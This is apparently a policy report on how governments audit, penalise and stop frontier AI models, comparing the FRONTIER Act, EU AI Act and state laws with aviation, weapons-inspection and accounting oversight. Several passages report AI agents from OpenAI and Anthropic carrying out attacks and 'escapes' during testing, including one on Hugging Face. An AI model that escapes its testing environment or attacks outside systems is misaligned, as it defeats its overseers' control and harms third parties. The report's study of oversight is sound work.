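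Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test models to reassure the public without sincerely trying to find problems, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. A developer that volunteers for testing can choose an easy test and announce that its model passed.

Both are probably right, but about different companies. A careful developer may become less open once a law makes its auditor a source of evidence. A careless one would reveal little in a voluntary audit, so a legal requirement can achieve more with it. Since careless developers are the larger danger, the requirement seems worth some loss of openness from careful ones.

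A careful developer could also keep inviting its own evaluators, as Anthropic does with METR, and fix what they find before the IVO arrives. But the bill entitles the IVO to any information reasonably necessary for its assessment, which would probably include those evaluators' reports. If regulators punished companies for faults that invited evaluators had found and the companies had promptly fixed, companies would stop inviting them.

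### Pilots who report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such close calls. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA understands aviation but has no power over pilots. Its staff read each report, sometimes call the pilot for more detail, remove anything that would identify the pilot, and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has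 received roughly two million reports.

FAA rules bar the agency from using pilots' reports to NASA to punish them, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years.

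Under this arrangement, the FAA still gets information from its own inspectors and radar, and NASA tells it about mistakes that they would miss. But frank reporting does not ensure that anyone acts. Pilots had filed voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters near Washington for years before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people.

Removing names from reports would protect AI engineers less well than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, but perhaps a dozen people would know that the weapons filter on an unreleased model had failed a test, and their managers could guess who had reported it. A confidential channel for AI employees would therefore also need a legal ban on retaliation. Reports would still have to identify the company, because an enforcer cannot get a model repaired without knowing whose it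 is.

### Weapons inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq hid much of what it had. The UN had no intelligence service, so UNSCOM relied on governments for aerial photographs, tips and many of its inspectors. With this help, it found and destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons.

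UNSCOM also began to intercept Iraqi security forces' communications to learn how Iraq moved evidence before inspectors arrived. Some of these forces also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the information was useful to a government that wanted to overthrow him. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy for its own purposes, partly without UNSCOM's knowledge.

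The inspections had already ended by then. UNSCOM's staff had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq refused to let them return. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse for obstructing them, so the intelligence ties were not the only cause of the breakdown. But the newspaper reports made the accusation hard to dismiss and reduced support for UNSCOM in the Security Council.

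The UN itself hired and paid the inspectors of UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted information from intelligence services but refused to give them any in return. These changes solved much of UNSCOM's problem with independence. UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 without waiting for it to resolve its remaining questions. American investigators later concluded that the stockpiles no longer existed.

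An auditor inside a frontier developer would also hold information that others want. Intelligence agencies would value knowing the company's security weaknesses, and prosecutors might find evidence for an unrelated case. If an agency used an audit for either purpose even once, all developers, especially foreign ones, would have reason to distrust the next auditor.

### Keeping interview notes from prosecutors

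The aviation and Iraq examples both support having a body other than the enforcer collect information given in confidence. But UNSCOM's formal separation from American intelligence was not enough, so a law also has to limit what passes between the two bodies and what the recipient may do with it. The FRONTIER Act separates the IVO from the government but does not limit how the government may use what it receives from the IVO.

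Congress could let officials see an IVO's findings and the test results behind them but not notes that reveal which employee said what. Prosecutors who wanted to bring a case would gather their own evidence. Following Blix's rule, the enforcer could send the auditor any number of tips, but the auditor would send back only findings about the risks it was there to assess.

This would work well for the engineer whose team never tested the final filter, because the auditor could run the test and report the result without mentioning her. It would work less well if she said that a manager had told staff to leave a bad result out of the safety report, because a test can't show what the manager said. The auditor could look for messages that confirm her account. If it found none, it could report the allegation as unconfirmed, and the enforcer could investigate with its own powers.

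Some guilty managers would probably escape punishment under such a rule. Aviation regulators accept this for honest mistakes but not for crimes, and AI oversight would need a similar exception for falsified evidence. Before an interview, the auditor should tell people which admissions it would have to pass on to the regulator.

### A safe harbour that cheats cannot use

A safe harbour is a legal promise to reduce or waive penalties for those who disclose or cooperate in specified ways. It addresses the company's reluctance rather than the employee's. Suppose a developer discovers an accidental violation that would cost $50 million to repair. As in the earlier example, the violation has a 30% chance of bringing a $667 million penalty if the company stays silent, an expected cost of about $200 million. If the company comes forward, the enforcer is certain to know and has a 50% chance of acting,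 so the company expects to pay about $333 million plus the repair and does better to stay silent. If the law waives the penalty for companies that disclose, coming forward costs only the $50 million repair.

But the same waiver would help a company that broke the rule on purpose. It could gain $200 million by launching early, confess just before the audit, pay $50 million for the repair and keep $150 million. The FAA's requirement that the violation be inadvertent would exclude this company in principle, but intent is hard to prove.

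It is safer to take back the gain as well. The EPA's policy on self-reported violations reduces penalties but lets the agency recover what the company gained by not complying. Under that rule, the developer in the example would return the $200 million, pay for the repair and end up $50 million worse off than if it had complied.

The disclosure should also come before the auditor asks about the problem and be specific enough for someone else to reproduce it. Otherwise a company could send the regulator a long list of vague worries and later claim to have disclosed whatever went wrong. The waiver should cover fines only, so that the enforcer could still stop a dangerous model.

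### Triggers that leave less to judgement

Fixed triggers for referral can protect auditors as well as the public. METR and Redwood worried about discouraging future invitations. Auditors have less cause for that worry when the law requires them to refer a finding, and the company has less reason to blame them. Employees would also know in advance which facts will reach the enforcer.

A good trigger depends on something another person can check. A law could require referral if the company withholds records, sells a different version of the model from the one the auditor tested, or has a model that completes a specified dangerous task despite its filters. Another trigger could be an IVO's opinion that planned repairs are inadequate. Under the bill's timetable, that opinion would then go straight to the Under Secretary by day 21, and the law could require an answer within, say, ten days. This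 would cover many serious faults whose harm is not yet imminent.

Companies would learn the limits and might stay just inside them, much as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just below the pollution limit. The law should therefore also let auditors refer unlisted dangers to the regulator.

Referrals are unlikely to overwhelm the Commerce Department, as they could a regulator that oversees thousands of companies. If all five frontier developers were covered, the six-month rule would produce at least ten assessment reports a year, few enough for officials to read every one. A false alarm just before a launch could still cost a company a great deal, so the department would need staff who could repeat the auditor's test within a few days.

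## The penalties and orders behind an audit

Once officials have repeated an auditor's test and confirmed a fault, they have to decide how to respond. Depending on the law, they may be able to ask more questions, stop the model or do something in between.

### Six sanctions by weight

An enforcer can demand information, require a correction, publish a finding, fine the company, restrict the model or suspend it, roughly in order of increasing severity. The table shows what each sanction would require of an auditor who found that a model's weapons filters fail.

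| Sanction | What the auditor has to supply | How soon it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | A specific reason to ask, such as a gap in the test records | The letter can go out the same day, but a reply takes weeks |
| Required correction | A fault that officials can reproduce, and a repair that would fix it | Days or weeks, depending on the repair |
| Public finding | Conclusions that the company has had a chance to correct, without details that would help an attacker | About a month |
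| Fine | Proof that the company broke a particular duty, strong enough to survive an appeal | Months or years |
| Restriction | Tests showing which users or functions create the danger | Days, if the law allows emergency orders |
| Suspension | Evidence of a grave danger that a narrower order would not contain | Days, if the law allows emergency orders |

A suspension is more severe than a fine but can be imposed much sooner. A fine punishes past conduct, so the enforcer has to prove that the company broke a rule, which usually takes records of who knew what and when. An order to restrict or suspend a model prevents future harm, so it can be justified even if nobody is at fault for the danger. An auditor who gets past a model's weapons filter on Monday may have enough evidence for an order by Tuesday but need months to show that managers broke a rule.

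### What the EU AI Act allows

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that on August 2 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate frontier models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office.

Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert has to describe the facts and give reasons but does not have to prove the risk. A private auditor cannot issue an alert, though it could give its report to the panel. The Commission can choose whether to act on an alert.

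Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its safety documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission needs very little evidence to send a request, so an auditor's unconfirmed suspicion could be enough.

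Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it on the Commission's behalf. This is the closest the Act comes to combining neutral auditing with enforcement, because a developer that denies the experts access risks a fine.

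Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. A private auditor's report is therefore not enough by itself, and the Commission would first have to evaluate the model or appoint someone to do it. This takes time but protects the company from a single mistaken report. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these measures are heavier, the article does not expressly require an evaluation first, only that they be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence.

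The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can face a fine. The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers a fix in those talks, the Commission can make it legally binding. This power is useful because Short and Toffel found that companies were less likely to keep promises made under threat.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and let it respond to the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The process takes time. Under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and did not fine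 it until December 2025.

### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on August 29 according to Mondaq. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that the AI Office also launched a tool for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

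The Commission then turned to the attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had carried out during testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission contacted both companies in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies more specific questions on November 6, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

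In early December, Bloomberg's sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore used only the lightest of its powers against the two companies and fined neither. Its December 2 requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images came under the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

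The November questions came almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face. That is not long for a new regulator, and asking questions first is sensible, but the same delay would be far too long if a model were helping people make weapons.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told reporters that both companies had reported incidents but officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their AI agents are doing. A company cannot hand over facts it doesn't have, so a regulator that relies on information requests needs evaluators who can investigate directly.

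The first case may depend on whether the Act covers these attacks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree. The Act exempts some research and development done before a product reaches the market, and the companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. But KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. Bloomberg's sources also said that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the companies win this argument, the EU's sanctions may not reach a model until it is close to release, when a company has the most to lose from stopping.

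### Audits in Illinois and fines in New York

Illinois has passed the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. The law, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2028, and its audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examine its internal controls and identify material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

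An audit can give a prosecutor the evidence needed for a fine. The law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, so an auditor who finds that managers skipped a promised test has also found a likely violation. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in their audits. If companies send awkward questions through their lawyers, the auditor may never see the answers. In describing the law, Cooley mentions enforcement by the attorney general but no power to stop a model, and a yearly audit would be a poor basis for an emergency order anyway.

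New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large developers face these fines for violations such as failing to report an incident, publishing a false statement or not following their own safety frameworks. The law does not require an audit, so the attorney general would have to learn that a company had not followed its framework from the company's own reports, an employee or the press.

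A pending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would fill that gap by requiring each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether it had followed its framework. The verifier would also check whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings and whether its redactions were lawful. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier with no financial stake in them. After that, they could use only state-accredited verifiers.

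The bill would also have the verifier publish the summary within 60 days. In Illinois, the company publishes it. A company can publish a mild summary of a critical report, so New York's arrangement would make a public finding a more serious sanction. But the state would see the full report only if it asked, which a busy attorney general might not do. The bill would be stronger if the verifier had to send the state the full report automatically.

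### The FRONTIER Act's fines

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives sets fines of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. The Attorney General could sue to collect the fines or ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who opt in could do the same.

The fines mostly punish a company for obstructing or evading oversight. A very large developer could owe fines for failing to hire an IVO, withholding records from it, missing a reporting deadline or misleading the government. The bill sets no fine for leaving a dangerous fault unrepaired. If an IVO reported that a developer's weapons filters were inadequate, the developer could reply on time that it intends to do nothing, and it would owe no fine for that decision unless it had also broken its own published framework.

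A company therefore has some reason to promise little in its framework, although the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. Congress could close the gap by letting the Under Secretary order a repair once an IVO finds a fault and government staff confirm it. A company that ignored the order would face the daily fine.

### Stopping a model by emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model if the Secretary found that developing, releasing or internally using it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give the facts and reasons in writing. If the Commerce Department had already published methods for judging such a risk, the Secretary would have to apply them and include the results. An auditor who had used the same methods would save the department time.

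An order could cover all uses of the model or only some. For example, if a model's weapons filters were broken, the Secretary could stop it from answering advanced biology questions but let programmers keep using it. The Secretary would have to state in the order what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model, so a company could not avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

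The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get a chance to fix the problem and be heard first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to allow it.

1. The company has until June 11 to request a hearing.
2. If it waits until then, the Secretary has until July 11 to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
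3. The provisional order lapses on July 16, so the Secretary has only a few days to issue a final order.
4. A final order issued on July 15 would last until October 13. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but would need a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn an order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The company could lose six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the case. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the company might never get an ordinary court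 review.

Anyone who defied an order could be fined $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their systems. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which came just before the bill, began in such a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act's orders would reach unreleased models, since they cover development and internal use. As written, the two bills would also conflict, because the FRONTIER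 Act would make its own orders the only way for the federal government to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

### What the fines would cost a developer

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. The next table compares the maximum penalties with that figure.

| Penalty | Maximum | Compared with $47 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
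| New York, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes of revenue |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 34 minutes of revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $1 million a day | 0.8% of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | 7.8% of daily revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | 15.5% of daily revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | $1.4 billion, or 11 days of revenue |

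The EU's limit on fines depends on a company's annual turnover, meaning its actual revenue in the previous financial year. A run rate instead projects revenue from a short recent period over a full year. If a company earned $10 billion last year and now has a run rate of $47 billion, the EU could fine it at most $300 million, not $1.4 billion. The daily fines have a different weakness, which is that they don't rise at all as the company grows.

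The American fines can be larger than they look because each violation can be fined separately. If a developer withheld three sets of records for 30 days and a court counted each set as a violation, the maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act would be $90 million. That is still less than one day of Anthropic's revenue at its stated rate.

In the earlier deterrence example, a penalty had to be about $667 million to outweigh a $200 million gain. A single violation penalized at $1 million a day would have to continue for almost two years to cost that much. An EU fine of $1.4 billion would be enough even if the chance of paying were only about 14%. But the developer would have to believe that the Commission would impose a fine close to the maximum, and the Commission has yet to fine any frontier developer under the Act.

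Even a fine of $10 million a day might not stop a company from defying an emergency order. If the model brought in a tenth of Anthropic's stated revenue, it would earn about $13 million a day, more than the fine. Revenue isn't profit, and the company would have other reasons to obey, but the threat of prison would probably deter it more than the fine.

### When companies believe the threat

A fine worth a few minutes of a company's revenue will not change the company's decision about a launch, even if the enforcer imposes it reliably. Such a fine may still get the company to file reports on time, and a public record of violations could drive customers away. New York's fines seem suited to those purposes.

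Officials may hesitate to impose a very heavy sanction, such as shutting down a model that many people depend on. The FRONTIER Act's partial restrictions are therefore a more believable threat than its power to suspend a whole model. A company that expects officials to block one dangerous function has a reason to fix the fault before they do.

An enforcer also needs enough staff to judge the evidence. The EU can bring in independent experts, but there are few to choose from. METR, which advises the AI Office, also has a team inside Anthropic and a project with OpenAI. The Act requires appointed experts to be independent of AI developers, so the Commission would have to decide whether free use of a company's models, or a desk in its offices, disqualifies an evaluator. A strict rule might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

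Political backing may be harder to secure than staff. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States. The Commission might hesitate to restrict an American model if it expected Washington to retaliate against European exports. Companies can anticipate this hesitation, so they may take the Commission's threats less seriously.

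Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss, would make the final decision on an emergency order. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. A president who opposed restrictions on AI companies could thus make the power useless without repealing it. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, by margins that Lau and colleagues put at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. They could hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but they could not issue an emergency order.

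The bill's fines depend less on the administration, because state attorneys general could also sue. Democrats won that office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, and some of the new attorneys general may be willing to sue. However, a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause a state's case, so a Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could file its own case and settle for a small sum. Letting the state's case continue unless a judge found the federal one adequate would reduce that risk.

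### Mistakes in both directions

An enforcer can mistakenly stop a safe model or leave a dangerous one on sale. Suppose 100 of 2,000 model releases are dangerous, and an auditor's test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The test will flag 90 dangerous models and 190 safe ones, so a flagged model has only a 32% chance of being dangerous.

If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous models again but only 19 of the 190 safe ones. A model that fails both tests would then have an 81% chance of being dangerous. But if the enforcer acts only when a model fails both tests, it would miss 19 dangerous models instead of 10.

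The enforcer can reduce both kinds of error by imposing a short, narrow restriction after the first failed test and extending it only if a second team confirms the result. The FRONTIER Act's provisional and final orders would allow this, but the bill does not require a second team, and the department would have to finish the repeat test within about six weeks.

How much evidence officials need before issuing an order also depends on what the order would cost. If suspending a model would cost the public $2 billion and prevent a $100 billion catastrophe, the suspension is worthwhile when the chance of that catastrophe exceeds 2%. If restricting one function would prevent the same catastrophe at a cost of $100 million, the restriction is worthwhile when the chance exceeds 0.1%. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but officials can act on weaker evidence when an order costs less, so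 an auditor should identify the narrowest restriction that would work.

### The case against stopping powers

Some critics would let enforcers fine companies but not stop a model. An official who can halt a company's main product can also use the threat to punish a critic or help a rival. A mistaken order harms innocent users, including security teams that use AI to find and fix software flaws. Stopping an American model also does nothing about a foreign one with the same abilities. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

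The power to stop a model carries a real risk of political abuse, but leaving it out of an AI law would not take it away from the government. A president might still try to use emergency powers, export controls or government contracts against a developer, with fewer rules about evidence. The FRONTIER Act would limit the government as well as the company, because it would bar other federal attempts to stop a model on the same grounds. It would also require the Secretary to notify Congress within three days and publish final orders.

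The bill's weakest protection against abusive orders is court review, because it comes so late. An abusive order could do most of its damage in six weeks, especially if it delayed a launch while a rival went ahead. Congress could let a court review a provisional order within, say, ten days, with the order staying in force until the court rules. The company would get a prompt answer but couldn't release a dangerous model while it waited.

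Foreign competition only weakens the case for stopping a model if someone else already offers the same dangerous help. Even then, another widely used source could give more people access to that help. A restriction on weapons advice would also still let the company compete in almost everything its customers pay for.

If fines were the only penalty, a company could still release a dangerous model, and it might expect to earn more from the release than it would pay. Some companies would hold the model back anyway, but Virkkunen said in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that competition could push companies to release products they had not tested enough. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

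An enforcer most needs the power to stop a model in the days before launch. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and no order can recall every copy. Even if the company keeps the weights private, attackers may have collected what they wanted by the time an order arrives.

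## Licensing auditors and checking their work

An official who stops a launch because of an auditor's report is trusting that the auditor was competent and honest. Governments have four main ways to make that trust reasonable, and each corrects a different fault.

| Tool | Fault it corrects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entry rules | Auditors who lack the skills or have obvious ties to developers | A qualified auditor can become careless later |
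| Inspection of finished audits | Careless or false work that outsiders would not notice | Inspectors see only the audits they choose |
| Withdrawal of a licence | Auditors who lie or keep failing | There may be nobody to replace them |
| Liability | Careless work that harms people outside the company | A small auditor can't pay for a large disaster |

In the earlier condition for honest reporting, inspection raises the chance that someone exposes a false report, and license withdrawal and liability increase what the auditor loses if that happens.

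### The accounting board that followed Enron

Large American accounting firms used to check one another's work, in a system called peer review. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and its accounts turned out to have hidden large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. At about the same time, Deloitte completed a peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean opinion.

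In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise firms that audit public companies. The board registers these firms, sets auditing standards and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 public-company clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it does not need money from the auditors.

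The board's inspectors pick some of a firm's finished audits, mostly risky ones, then read the records and question the people who did the work. They publish the faults they find in individual audits without naming the client. If they criticise the firm's quality control as a whole, the board keeps the criticism secret for a year and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem. An inspector of AI auditors could also use the threat of publication to get firms to fix such problems.

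Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether the inspections made investors trust company accounts more. If they did, share prices should have moved more when a company announced unexpectedly high or low profits. The new oversight began at different times for different auditors and companies, which helped the researchers separate its effect from that of other reforms in the same law. Investors did respond more strongly to earnings news after the oversight began. This shows that they found the accounts more believable, but does not necessarily mean that the accounts were more accurate.

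Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the board could not inspect because foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Auditors from countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but both studies suggest that inspection works.

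Licensing and inspecting financial auditors hasn't made bad audits rare. In 2023, inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions. In 2024 the figure was 39%. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

KPMG also hired people from the board, who obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the records of those audits. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. A regulator of AI auditors would need to keep its inspection plans secret and restrict its staff from moving to the firms they inspect.

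The PCAOB was nearly abolished in 2025. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have transferred the board's work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the provision was removed in the Senate for procedural reasons. The SEC already appoints and can remove the board's members, and it approves the board's budget. The board's chair left in July 2025 at the SEC's request, and early in 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members.

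Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body can be independent of the auditors it inspects and still depend heavily on the government of the day. A fixed source of income and protection against dismissal would help, though in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the strongest such protection PCAOB members had.

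### A certifier that missed a fraud

European countries leave much of the checking of medical devices to private certifiers, which manufacturers choose and pay. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that made breast implants. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV's auditors visited eight times in ten years but announced each visit, and PIP hid the evidence before they came. The French regulator found the silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported that implants were rupturing. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

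Entry rules could not have prevented this, because TÜV was an experienced certifier with a good reputation. A German patient sued, arguing that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left compensation to national law.

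The German courts rejected the patient's claim. French courts disagreed with one another for years, until an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. By then, the EU had changed its rules to require an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

A law on AI audits should therefore specify what the auditor has to check. For the claim about biological weapons, it could require the auditor to confirm from the company's server records that customers are using the version it tested. Those records would serve the same purpose as PIP's invoices. Without such a requirement, an auditor deceived by a developer could later argue that it had no duty to check.

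### California's two tiers of auditor

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that made California the first state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq. Under one of them, AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California from January 1, 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of what a model can do may fall outside that definition, so some evaluators might not have to register.

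To register, an auditor lists its services, its certifications and the laws under which it conducts audits, and supplies a written operating procedure. This tells the state who the auditors are but does little to test their skill. The law's independence rules are stricter:

- An auditor may not take an audit if any financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
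- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months.

The last rule lets people leave a developer to become auditors but bars them from auditing their own recent work. It does not address auditors who hope to get a job at the developer they audit.

The first rule will be harder to apply. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR took no fee and could not have done the same work without the credits, but their value is large for a nonprofit. METR also used a model for the analysis from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, so that model could have shared some of the faults METR was trying to find. The agency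 should say in advance whether free access of this kind counts as a financial interest.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so someone could inspect them later. But according to Mondaq, the agency's power is to investigate alleged violations, after which it can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. If nobody complains, a careless audit could go unexamined for the full ten years.

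The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary upper tier. An auditor can apply to become an IVO by showing expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. An IVO may accept market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The company therefore cannot pay a bonus for a good report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that consider factors including conflicts of interest, misleading statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

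Developers who volunteer for an audit get a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording refers to whether an audit took place and doesn't mention whether the company passed it. A judge could therefore let a developer cite an audit whose warnings it had ignored, but the person suing could use the same warnings against the developer.

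Under an earlier draft of SB 813, courts would have had to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. That would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. Fathom sponsored the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis of another draft. AI Frontiers reported that SB 813 had failed, but Newsom later signed a weaker version.

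### What Newsom's experts recommended

Nine days later, Newsom made the deadlines earlier. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than the law requires, and until December 1, 2027 to set up the register of auditors. It also directs the agency to consult national experts and recommend stronger rules, including on whether to place IVOs inside developers' offices.

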